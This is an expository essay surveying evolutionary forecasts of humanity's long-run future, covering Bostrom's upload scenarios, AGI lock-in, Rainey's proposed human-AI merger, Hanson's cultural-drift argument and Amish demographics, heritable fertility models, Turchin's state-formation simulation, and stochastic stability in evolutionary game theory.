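In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that competition could eliminate what people value even if intelligence and technology kept advancing. He described two ways this could happen, both involving "uploads", computer emulations of scanned human brains.

In the first scenario, uploads save money by renting specialised modules to do their mental work. An upload rents one module to do its accounts, another to express its thoughts and another to make its decisions. More efficient competitors gradually replace the uploads that do this work themselves, until no complete minds remain. If the combinations of modules aren't conscious, the result is a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody to benefit from it.

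In the second, the workers are still conscious, but all they do is work. Humour, love, art and games were useful to our ancestors, or at least came with traits that were. If they stop being useful, selection will favour workers who do without them.

Bostrom argues that progress so far does not show that such outcomes are unlikely, because we would see a record of progress even if progress were very rare. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent observers evolved, every observer would live on one of the other planets.

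He also argues that present prosperity depends on an unusual gap between what people want and what would maximise their offspring. Few men try to donate as much sperm as possible, and couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. Uploads could copy themselves in moments, so a few that wanted many copies would be enough to close the gap. If the number of uploads doubled every month while the economy doubled every fifteen years, after one year there would be 4,096 times as many uploads sharing an economy about 5% larger, and average income would have fallen to about 1/3,900 of its starting level. In practice, the population would stop growing once uploads could no longer afford to run more copies, and by then they would have no money for hobbies either.

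Bostrom doubts that play and art would be much protected by their value as advertising. Human extravagance may work like a peacock's tail, which shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it. But many such displays evolved to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. An auditor could also certify an upload's abilities using fewer resources than a display would. And some displays aren't worth preserving, such as ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth.

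These arguments show that the scenarios are possible. Their likelihood depends on whether consciousness and enjoyment would use more resources than their contribution justifies once engineers can take minds apart and recombine them. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that they would. He concedes that mental modules might have to fit one another so closely that human-like minds remain the most efficient arrangement. People already hand over some of their mental work to AI, which makes the first scenario easier to picture, but there is no agreed test for whether those systems are conscious. Bostrom's evidence about fertility is stronger, but it doesn't bear on whether consciousness is efficient. He cites the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control and whose women have had nine children on average. Their example shows that culture can favour reproduction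 even in a rich society.

If evolution is heading toward one of these scenarios, Bostrom thinks the only dependable remedy is to change which traits succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their human qualities. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't, so selection would act between countries instead of within them. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. With no outside competitors, it could maintain inefficient policies. Bostrom doesn't conclude that we should build one now, because it could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

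### Copying values exactly

Digital minds might avoid Bostrom's scenarios if they copied their values without error. Engineers can store several copies of a file, compare them and correct any differences, so random mutation need not occur. If everyone also starts with the same values, selection can't change them however fierce the competition, just as it can't change Yudkowsky's encrypted machines.

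Bostrom considered exact copying of uploads and rejected it as an insufficient solution. The first generation of uploads would already vary, and some would willingly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Exact copying would preserve that preference too, and so help it spread. He saw no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population.

An upload's goals could also change after copying if it learned something, added a new ability or combined its modules with someone else's. A society could prevent this only by banning experiment and growth, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself. He suggests instead that an upload could copy itself before making a change and give the copy authority to reverse any change it disapproved of. This seems promising for one mind making one change, but after thousands of changes, each of which the previous version approved,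 the upload could still end up very different from the original.

Present AI partly supports this. Computers copy models on Hugging Face perfectly, yet Laufer and colleagues found steady trends from parent models to their children, because developers kept changing the copies on purpose. Exact copying is therefore a good objection to a forecast that relies on random errors, but a weaker one to a forecast in which somebody has both a reason and the power to change the values.

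### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi's paper leaves open whether competition would make the future bad. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count, because people chose it. Competition that people set up for a purpose, such as elections, doesn't count either.

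Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Assadi thinks most people wouldn't have chosen this if they could have decided together. Competition therefore seems to have overridden preferences across most of the world, and Hanson and Bostrom have no comparable real case. But farming wasn't an end state, because industry later transformed farming societies. Competition can probably make a way of life permanent only if technology stops changing, as Hanson also assumes.

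Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted.
- Strong coordination between independent powers could achieve the same thing by agreement.
- A strong advantage for defenders could let communities ignore their competitors.

He then turns these into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. Let $W$, $M$ and $D$ stand for world government, multilateral coordination and defensive advantage. If an evolutionary future is certain without all three, then

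$$P \ge P(\text{no }W)\; P(\text{no }M \mid \text{no }W)\; P(\text{no }D \mid \text{no }W\text{ or }M).$$

Someone who puts the three probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% has to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future. To get below 1%, they would need figures of about 20% at every step. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence about things nobody knows. He doesn't defend any particular numbers.

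The formula depends on the assumption that an evolutionary future is certain if none of the three conditions holds. Assadi gives reasons to doubt this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, and they have survived even though he thinks the policy makes them less competitive. He suggests that rapid technological change protects such practices, because the rules of competition change before selection can remove them. If the absence of all three conditions leads to an evolutionary future only half the time, the 21% falls to about 10%. Assadi expects this protection to weaken if technology and income eventually stop growing, which is plausible but may not happen for a very long time.

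Each of the three conditions has some precedent on a smaller scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day, with no outside authority to enforce the rules. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands had an effectively perfect defence against farmers. Political units have tended to grow larger, although there has never been a world government.

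Better technology could make agreements easier to verify, but also easier to cheat on. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear inspection. The code had to look legitimate to expert judges while secretly letting a country pass off fake warheads as real. The winner's program accepted objects that contained very little nuclear material. Assadi uses the case to question whether rivals could jointly build machines to enforce their treaties.

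### Lock-in

Early institutions might also determine the long-run future before competition can. Assadi considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. If AGI systems made the important decisions and enforced the laws, and their goals didn't change, a civilisation could keep its original values indefinitely. This is often called lock-in. To support the claim that it is feasible, Assadi cites *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

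AGI would remove several of the usual causes of change. Human leaders die, and their successors often disagree with them, but software has no natural lifespan. Books leave out some of what their authors had in mind, whereas an AI system could keep a detailed record of its founders' values and answer questions about it. If its goals drifted anyway, someone could restore an earlier version.

Some political constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive, so early choices can have lasting effects. But these institutions have also changed a great deal through reinterpretation, and an exact record of the original might not prevent this. A rule against cruelty to persons, for example, doesn't settle whether an uploaded mind is a person. Restoring an earlier version also requires somebody who notices the drift and still has the authority to reverse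 it.

Lock-in is also subject to Assadi's three conditions. A civilisation with perfectly stable values can still lose to a neighbour that wants only to expand, unless it governs the neighbour, has an agreement with it or can keep it out. If it met one of these conditions, evolutionary theory would be of very little use for predicting the end state. The values that lasted would be those of whoever set the AI's goals, and those values might be terrible. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

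### Merger into one evolutionary individual

Hanson and Bostrom expect some kinds of agent to replace others. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey suggests that humans and AI could instead become parts of a single new kind of individual.

Separate organisms have merged into one before. The complex cells of animals and plants began as a partnership between two microbes. One became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, and the two now reproduce together. Biologists call such events major transitions, after a 1995 book by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry.

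For selection to act on human–AI pairs, children would have to inherit both halves of the pair. They already inherit their parents' genes, but they would also need to receive their parents' AI as years of use had shaped it, passing on a working relationship between a particular kind of person and a particular kind of AI. Rainey thinks a simple rule would be enough: everyone carries an AI device, and parents copy its contents to their children's devices. He suspects that copying from one parent would work best, since children also get their mitochondria from one parent.

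Suppose some way of relying on an AI leads people to have 10% more surviving children. If the children inherit their parents' genes and AI, these human-AI pairs can become up to 10% more common each generation relative to others. If every child instead starts with the latest model from the same company, the children of successful pairs have the same AI as everyone else. Selection can still change human genes, but it can't build up adaptations of the human-AI pair.

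Rainey supports the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. His colleagues mixed them in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the half of the wells furthest from an equal mix and started two new wells from each of the others. After 35 rounds, the mixtures had survived. In a control where they chose wells at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every time. An outside rule can therefore make selection act on partnerships and overcome competition between the partners.

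However, the experimenters enforced their rule throughout. Rainey expects that partners would eventually evolve ways of staying together without the rule, but he bases this on theoretical models rather than on results from the bacteria. The experiment's 35 rounds took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations take about 900 years or more. A government would have to enforce the inheritance rule for centuries while the technology it applied to kept changing.

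Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three ways humans and AI could become entangled. AI could persist without reproducing and change the conditions under which people evolve. It could form its own reproducing lineages, which then partner with human ones. Or it could pass from parents to children, as in the 2023 proposal. Only the last two give the human-AI pair offspring of its own. Rainey places current large language models in the first group, because they persist through repeated retraining and updating but don't reproduce independently. So by his classification, the joint inheritance that a merger requires is largely missing today, although some parents hand down phones with their apps and accounts.

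Growing dependence on AI is weak evidence of a merger between humans and AI. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025), which summarises an article by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, lists AI's influence on people's choice of partners and their reliance on it for memory and decisions as early signs of a merger. But people depend on electricity in much the same way without forming a new organism with it.

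The three accounts also differ in tone on who would be in charge. Hochberg told the institute that a merger would not necessarily be threatening, since earlier transitions led to more complex and stable forms of life. Rainey's 2026 paper warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Creating AI would not protect them, because selection on the human-AI pair would favour whichever arrangement left the most descendants.

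Companies could make such a transition much faster than families. Yudkowsky argued that companies evolve poorly because their descendants hardly resemble them. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a system that others could copy to a new business. The new business would recruit its own staff and keep those who worked well with the system. Researchers could test this by checking whether spin-offs and franchises that start with a copy of the parent company's AI resemble the parent more closely than others do, and whether the resemblance persists in their own spin-offs.

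## Forecasts for human societies

Forecasts about human societies can draw on far more evidence than forecasts about star colonies, because societies have copied, conquered and outgrown one another for thousands of years. One of the most ambitious recent forecasts is again Hanson's. He expects today's dominant culture to decline over several centuries and groups such as the Amish to replace it. His forecast relies on the theory of cultural evolution, which describes how beliefs, practices and institutions change through learning, imitation and the success or failure of groups.

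### Copying and competition between groups

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson developed many of the standard models in the 1980s. People in these models are choosy about whom they copy. If they copy neighbours who seem to be doing well, successful practices spread by the replicator equation. People may also simply copy whatever is most common. If a practice has a share $p$ of the population and $D$ measures how strongly people conform, its share in the next generation is

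$$p' = p + D\,p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

With a conformity strength of $D = 0.5$, a practice that 60% of people follow rises to 62.4%, and one that 40% follow falls to 37.6%, even if the less common practice is more useful. Conformity can therefore preserve bad practices as well as good ones. It also helps neighbouring groups stay different when people move between them.

Another influence is which group people learn from. UC Merced's *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (2026) describes work by Paul Smaldino in which people prefer to copy whichever group knows local conditions better.

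Lasting differences between groups let selection act on whole groups. Suppose 80% of the people in one village help to defend it, and 20% do in another village of the same size. Helping is risky, and people copy those who stay at home, so the share of helpers in each village falls by five percentage points in a generation. If the well-defended village grows by half in that time and the other doesn't grow, the overall share of helpers rises from 50% to 51%, although the share fell in both villages. If the well-defended village grows by only 20%, the overall share falls to about 48%.

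Selection of this kind tends to be slow because whole groups rarely die out. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that a practice that benefits groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. A practice that gives a huge advantage can spread faster. *Cultural Evolution 2* gives the example of industrialisation, which forced other countries to industrialise, but says the same may not hold for ideas that are only moderately useful.

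### Whether culture copies well enough

Critics of evolutionary models of culture object that culture has nothing like genes, which are discrete units that cells copy almost perfectly. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people mostly reconstruct ideas instead of copying them. Someone retelling a folk tale, for example, rebuilds it from the parts they remember and their own sense of how such stories go. If every retelling changes the tale a lot, selection among tales may have no lasting effect.

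Boyd and Richerson, together with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, replied in 2008 that cultural evolution does not require discrete units or accurate copying by individuals. The Price equation also works for traits that vary continuously, and a group can preserve a practice even if each member copies it badly. For example, a learner who misreads what another person is doing 20% of the time can reduce the error rate to about 1.2% by watching eleven people who all do the same thing and adopting what most of them seem to be doing.

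That calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If everyone tends to make the same mistake, watching more people doesn't help. Henrich, Boyd and Richerson reply that when people's minds strongly bias an idea towards certain versions, only a few versions survive retelling, and selection can then act among those.

This seems a good defence of the claim that selection can shape culture. It is less helpful to a forecaster, who also needs to know which versions of a cultural trait people's minds favour and which new ones people will invent, neither of which the theory of selection supplies.

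### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson's 1998 model of space settlement relied on fierce competition, but lately he has worried about too little of it. He discussed his essay *Beware Cultural Drift* in April 2024 on The Jim Rutt Show, in *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, and he gives a short version of the argument in *Our Big Oops*. He compares cultural evolution to driving a car, which can stay on the road only if it isn't going too fast, the road isn't too winding and the steering works. Cultures can stay adaptive only if there are enough of them, the bad ones fail quickly, and neither the cultures nor their surroundings change too fast. In an interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he argued that all four conditions have worsened since 1700.

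| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures and one worldwide elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease destroy failing cultures | Mainly differences in fertility |
| Pace of outside change | World population doubles in about 1,000 years | World economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Deliberate cultural change | Most people resist it | Activists and youth movements promote it |

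Hanson uses "culture" to mean norms that people can't easily change on their own, such as the usual age of marriage. He accepts that technology and business practices are improving at record speed, because a single firm can try something new. But he argues that a norm everyone shares can improve only through competition between whole cultures, much as a species' basic body plan can change only through competition between species. As evidence that competition at this level matters, he says that fragmented habitats such as coral reefs and rivers have produced more of today's life than large uniform ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones.

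Without enough selection, Hanson expects norms to wander at random or slip back towards habits that suited our foraging ancestors. He thinks this already explains some of the modern taste for travel, leisure and democracy, as well as the decline of religion and large families. From there his forecast runs as follows:

1. World population peaks and then falls, and the economy shrinks with it.
2. Innovation nearly stops, because Hanson thinks it roughly follows economic activity.
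3. Societies become less liberal once openness no longer brings them useful inventions.
4. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) keep doubling every 20 years and come to dominate the world within a few centuries.
5. Their descendants grow rich and form a new world culture, which drifts and declines in its turn.

Hanson calls this his rough best guess and compares it to the fall of Rome. In *Cultural Rationality*, he bets on these groups because they have grown fast and stayed insular for over a century, through many upheavals. He also argues that the leaders of mainstream culture have less power over it than chief executives have over their companies' cultures, which chief executives regularly fail to keep from decaying. However, a century is a short record for forecasting several centuries ahead.

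The claim that cultural variety has been lost is plausible, but nobody has measured the loss. When Ivan raised the idea of a global index of cultural variety, Hanson said the hard part was weighing different kinds of difference against one another. He added that even ten distinct cultures would be far fewer than hundreds of thousands. His case for maladaptation is also uneven. Low fertility plainly reduces the number of successors a culture leaves by birth, but he also lists mental illness, drug addiction and over-regulation without giving evidence that they reduce that number.

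*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, which responds to a talk Hanson gave in 2024, raises a different difficulty. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should, so it isn't obvious what has gone wrong. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson answers that people who want anything to last through their descendants need those descendants to exist. That is a reason to care about the forecast, but it doesn't make it more likely to be true.

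Ivan later wrote in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* that the weakest step is the collapse of innovation. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, particularly a paper by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that its results "are not a forecast". Boyd doubts that population matters so much now that universities and laboratories specialise in producing knowledge. He said that he would worry if there were only 100,000 people, but that ten billion is a lot. Hanson thinks Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

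Hanson agrees that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy and innovation growing, but doubts that it will arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thinks are left. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls this forecast quite pessimistic, and it looks even more pessimistic now that AI is taking over parts of AI research. If machines do the inventing, a shrinking population need not stop progress. But AI wouldn't necessarily correct maladaptive norms. Hanson thinks it would add to selection among cultures only if AI systems were free to evolve their own cultures.

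### The arithmetic of insular groups

A small group's prospects depend on how many children its members have, how many of those children stay, and how many children everyone else has. Suppose women in the group have $b_G$ births each, the group keeps a fraction $r$ of its children, and women elsewhere have $b_M$ births. If we ignore what the leavers add to the majority, each generation multiplies the ratio of the group to everyone else by

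$$\frac{b_G\,r}{b_M}.$$

Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the population, has six births per woman and keeps 85% of its children, while everyone else has 1.6 births per woman. The ratio of the group to everyone else starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of about 3.2 per generation, so the group reaches half of the population in about six generations, or 150 to 180 years. If the group has four births per woman and keeps 60% of its children, the factor is only 1.5 and reaching half takes about 17 generations, or more than 400 years.

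Leavers can make a much bigger difference than this suggests. If they join the majority and have families of the usual size there, the group's share eventually settles at

$$\frac{b_G\,r - b_M}{b_G - b_M},$$

provided that the top of the fraction is positive. With six births and 85% retention, the group ends up with about 80% of the population and passes half only slightly later than before. With four births and 60% retention it never passes a third, because its own leavers keep refilling the majority. To reach half at four births, it would have to keep more than 70% of its children.

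Ivan raised a similar objection with Hanson, in words rather than with a formula. Very religious families in Israel have many children, some of whom become more moderate, and some of the moderates' children become secular. European cities survived for centuries although deaths exceeded births, because people kept arriving from the countryside. A low-fertility culture might therefore last indefinitely by drawing in people born into other cultures. Hanson replied that people join modern culture because it is large and attractive, and that they wouldn't rebuild it once it had declined. The formula can't settle this because it assumes that the majority culture stays equally attractive however small it gets.

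The Amish are growing at close to the rate in the faster example. *The Amish have been breeding themselves for plainness* (2022) repeats estimates that their population in North America grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to 374,000 in 2022. Families had five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children joined the church. At that pace, the Amish population doubles roughly every 20 years. Hanson puts it at 400,000 now, so it would take nearly 290 years to match the world's present population if that pace continued.

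Such projections are very sensitive to the assumed growth rates. *Cultural Evolution 2* projects, not entirely seriously, that the Amish will be a majority in the United States in about 400 years. If they kept doubling every 20 years while the rest of the American population stayed at 340 million, it would take only about 200 years.

Evidence about other religious groups is less favourable to Hanson. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* checks a 2010 book in which the political scientist Eric Kaufmann predicted that high religious fertility would make societies more religious. In the United States, fertility and retention have since clearly fallen among evangelical Protestants, Hispanic Catholics and Mormons. The Quiverfull movement, whose members reject birth control, numbered in the tens of thousands in 2010. Even if it doubled every 18 years, it would make up less than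 1% of the US population in 2100.

The Amish haven't had such a sharp decline, and the Haredim are still growing as a share of Israel's population. A comment on the same essay quotes an estimate that 10–15% of young Amish leave, compared with 18–24% in the past. It also puts the Amish population at about 5,000 in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, which would mean it doubled every 16 years, so growth may have slowed since 2000. The essay adds that farmland is becoming less affordable for the Amish and that farming families tend to be larger. There wouldn't be enough land for an Amish majority to live as the Amish do now, and nobody knows how large its families would be.

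Hanson's main precedent is early Christianity, which he says doubled its numbers in the Roman Empire every 20 years for three centuries. But early Christians won many converts, and death rates were so high that births alone could hardly have produced such growth. The Amish accept converts but attract very few, so they would have to match that growth almost entirely with their own children.

### Inherited fertility

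Selection for large families might also work without any insular groups, if people inherit a tendency to have more children. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built this idea into the United Nations' method of projecting population. The UN method assumes that once a country's birth rate has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this with a rule from animal breeding,

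$$\Delta f = \frac{h^2}{g}\,(\theta - f).$$

Here $f$ is the average number of births per woman, $h^2$ is heritability (the share of the variation that genes account for), and $g$ is the number of five-year steps in a generation. $\theta$ is the number of children in the average child's family. It is larger than $f$ because large families contain more of the children. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average is two births per woman, but the average child grows up in a family with 2.5 children.

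Collins and Page used a heritability of 0.3, in the middle of the range from twin and family studies, and six steps per generation. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts, which makes $\theta$ one larger than $f$. Under these assumptions, average fertility rises by 0.05 births per woman every five years. Fertility in a country with 1.6 births per woman would return to the replacement level of 2.1 in 50 years and keep rising after that.

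Collins and Page's median projection puts the world population at 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion under the standard method, and Europe's at about 800 million instead of 660 million. They acknowledge that this assumes no new cultural changes that reduce births, and they don't consider such changes unlikely. The heritability of fertility can also change. Among Danish women, it was close to zero before the transition to modern birth rates and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it.

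*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which children inherit a preference for large or small families but can also copy their peers' lifestyles. When a lifestyle with few children first appears, it spreads quickly among people who were already inclined towards it. People who want many children regardless then leave more descendants, and fertility recovers. Fertility stays low only if people keep inventing new lifestyles that lead to small families. They have arguably done so for well over a century, with longer education, better contraception and careers for women.

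In reply to Collins and Page and others, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, show that inherited fertility doesn't guarantee growth. Let $F_H$ be the number of daughters a woman of a high-fertility type has, and $p_H$ the chance that each daughter takes after her. If nobody joins from outside, the type shrinks whenever

$$p_H F_H < 1.$$

A group that keeps 85% of its children as members needs more than about 2.35 births per woman to maintain its numbers, even if every child survives.

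In one worked example, women of the high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters on average, and other women have 0.33. A daughter of a high-fertility mother has an 80% chance of being high-fertility herself, and a daughter of any other mother has a 25% chance. In the long run, about three-quarters of the population is high-fertility, yet the population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. Parents' and children's family sizes are strongly correlated throughout, so such a correlation can't show that a population will grow.

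Arenberg and colleagues also looked at 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for 60% of the world's births. They compared women born between the early 1950s and the late 1980s by how many children they had had by age 30. The number fell in all but two countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and type of settlement. These data count less against Collins and Page than they appear to, because Collins and Page apply their rule only after a country's birth rate has fallen. Arenberg and colleagues make a stronger objection when they point out that the rule implies steadily rising fertility in developed countries, which hasn't happened over the past half-century.

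Measurements suggest that ordinary families pass on fertility only weakly. In developed countries, each extra sibling goes with about 4% more children, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*. If one person has 1.6 children, someone with three more siblings would typically have 1.8. Insular groups are different because they pass on a whole way of life, so the Amish could keep growing even if selection had very little effect in the rest of the population. Neither side of this dispute can predict whether Amish women will still have five children in 2150.

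### Warfare and the spread of large states

Societies have also replaced one another by conquest, and modellers have tested an evolutionary theory of this process against history. In 2013 Peter Turchin and colleagues published a simulation of how large states spread across Africa, Europe and Asia. Turchin is a founder of cliodynamics, which uses mathematical models to study history. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, his broader theory is that warfare drives the development of hierarchical societies and very large empires.

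The simulation divided the land into squares about 100 kilometres wide. Each farming square started as a small independent society. Societies could acquire institutions that hold large populations together, such as a bureaucracy, but maintaining them took resources, so societies tended to lose them in peacetime. States attacked their neighbours, and the winners annexed territory and sometimes imposed their institutions on the losers. Large states with few of these institutions tended to break up. Horse-based military technologies, such as chariots and cavalry, spread outwards from the Eurasian steppe and made war more intense. Mountains made conquest harder.

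Turchin and colleagues compared their simulation's results with maps of real large states from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states existed. A version without the spread of military technology accounted for only 16%. This supports the idea that selection between groups helped build large states, since the costly institutions could spread in the simulation only because societies that had them won wars.

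The fit is less impressive than 65% sounds. The researchers already knew that horse warfare had come from the steppe, and most of the fit depends on that fact. Anything else that spread from the steppe at a similar speed, such as trade, might have fitted the maps about as well. Because an empire covers many squares and can last for centuries, the maps contain far fewer independent cases than squares. The model also had parameters that the researchers could adjust.

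In 2022 Turchin and a larger team compared a range of possible causes of social complexity and found that agriculture and military technology predicted it best. This result is useful, but the evidence is narrower than the number of publications suggests. The review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which used the same database, Seshat.

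According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, historical data show that social complexity has increased more often than it has decreased, but societies have often shrunk because they failed to develop institutions for governing larger areas or coping with new conditions. Some went through several cycles of expansion and collapse. Hanson's expectation of a long decline therefore has precedents, but they don't show that too little competition was the cause. A test of his theory would need records of variety, selection and cultural change in many past societies, to see whether those with the worst combinations of the three declined more often. Nobody has built a model to test this, so his forecast hasn't passed even the kind of test that Turchin's simulation did.

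Fitting the past is easier than forecasting because historians can supply the inputs. Turchin and colleagues gave their simulation the locations where farming had spread and where the horse technologies began. A forecaster has to predict the equivalent inputs, including inventions nobody has thought of yet. Someone running the same simulation in 1500 would have expected the strongest states to keep forming within reach of the steppe. Over the next four centuries, countries on the Atlantic coast built the largest overseas empires, using ocean-going ships and guns that the model didn't include.

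## Why small assumptions change the predicted end state

Some evolutionary models predict opposite outcomes when a single assumption changes slightly, so even a forecaster who knew every future invention could get the end state wrong. Economists worked out much of the mathematics behind this in the 1990s, using very simple games.

### Two stable states

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which a strategy's success depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in the early 1970s to explain why fighting animals often hold back. Social scientists later applied it to people, who learn and imitate strategies instead of inheriting them.

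Suppose the members of a population keep meeting in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators earn 4 each. Someone who cooperates with a defector earns 0, and a defector always earns 3. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns $4x$ on average, so cooperating pays better only when more than three-quarters of the population does it. Under the replicator equation, the share of cooperators changes at the rate

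$$\dot x = x(1-x)(4x-3).$$

A population that starts with 76% cooperators ends with only cooperators, while one that starts with 74% ends with none. Both end states are stable, meaning the population returns to them after a small disturbance. A forecaster relying on a survey with a margin of error of three percentage points couldn't tell which of the two to expect. Boyd and Richerson's conformity rule also has two stable states, with the dividing line at 50%.

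### How rare deviations select one state

Random noise can remove this dependence on the starting point. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) assumes that players usually make the best choice but occasionally deviate from it, by mistake or as an experiment. A population then can't get permanently stuck, because enough people might deviate at once to tip it into the other state. Over a long enough period, the share of time it spends in each state no longer depends on where it started. As deviations become rarer, it typically spends nearly all its time in one state, which economists call stochastically stable. Peyton Young published a similar result in the same journal issue.

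Suppose 100 people play the game above, and in each round everyone chooses whatever would have been best against the previous round's choices. If everyone is cooperating, about 25 people have to deviate in the same round before the rest prefer to defect. If everyone is defecting, about 75 have to deviate before the rest prefer to cooperate. When each person deviates independently with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the chances of these two events are roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{25}$ and $\varepsilon^{75}$. With a deviation rate of 1%, a switch to defection is about $10^{100}$ times as likely as a switch to cooperation. The population therefore spends nearly all its time defecting, although everyone would earn more if everyone cooperated.

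The prediction depends on the payoffs. A cooperator earns 2 against a population split evenly between the two strategies, and rare deviations make defection the predicted end state if a defector earns more than 2 against the same population. Economists who measured the defector's payoff as 2.1 when it was really 1.9 would predict the wrong end state.

### Bergin and Lipman's theorem

The method also assumes that people deviate equally often in every state. Harris's example of survival of the flattest showed that the size of mutations can decide which population wins. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that the states in which mutations happen can matter just as much. They argued that if deviations are experiments, people already earning the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment, while people stuck in the worse state might experiment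 in the hope of escaping it.

Suppose the deviation rate is $\varepsilon$ when the population is in the region that leads to defection, but only $\varepsilon^4$ in the region that leads to cooperation. If the first rate is 10%, the second is one in 10,000. The chance of leaving cooperation is now roughly proportional to

$$(\varepsilon^4)^{25} = \varepsilon^{100},$$

compared with $\varepsilon^{75}$ for leaving defection. Rare deviations now select cooperation, even though the payoffs haven't changed. The two states are tied when the rate in the cooperative region is the third power of the other rate, because three times 25 is 75. In Bergin and Lipman's own example, where the two numbers of deviations are closer together, any power above 1.5 is enough to reverse the prediction in a large population.

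Their theorem covers any evolutionary process with a finite number of states. For any long-run outcome that is possible without deviations, some choice of small deviation rates will bring the process as close to that outcome as one likes. These outcomes include mixtures, so one could choose rates that make the population spend 30% of its time cooperating and 70% defecting.

The predicted end state can depend on how often cooperators and defectors deviate, even when the ratio between their rates is fixed. Suppose cooperators deviate one-hundredth as often as defectors. If both rates shrink towards zero in that proportion, defection still wins in the limit. If defectors deviate 1% of the time and cooperators 0.01%, the population spends nearly all its time defecting. If the rates are 20% and 0.2%, it spends nearly all its time cooperating. Real rates aren't infinitely small, so a forecaster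 needs to know the actual rates.

Either state could plausibly have fewer deviations. Bergin and Lipman's argument about satisfied people suggests that cooperators would deviate less. But if deviations are mistakes, people may take more care when they have more to lose. Someone who defects among cooperators earns 3 instead of 4, while someone who cooperates among defectors earns 0 instead of 3. Mistakes would then be rarer in the defecting population, which supports the original prediction. Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull built a model of this kind, in which players weigh the loss from a mistake against the effort of avoiding it. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that their result comes from the players' attention to losses and would hold even if avoiding mistakes took no effort.

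The end state therefore depends on why people deviate. It might also depend on history, as Bergin and Lipman point out in discussing work by Larry Blume. If people experiment less the longer they have been in a state, a state that by chance occurs often early on may become very hard to leave. In AI, many deviations are deliberate, as on Hugging Face, unlike the independent random noise in these models.

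### The length of the long run

Even when the theory predicts a single end state, the population may take a very long time to reach it. In the example with 100 people and a deviation rate of 1%, the chance that at least 25 people deviate in the same round is about $1.2 \times 10^{-27}$. At one round per second, a cooperating population would last on average about two billion times the age of the universe. Raising the deviation rate to 10% shortens the average wait to about 76,000 rounds, but in a population of 1,000 with that same rate, the wait is more than $10^{41}$ rounds.

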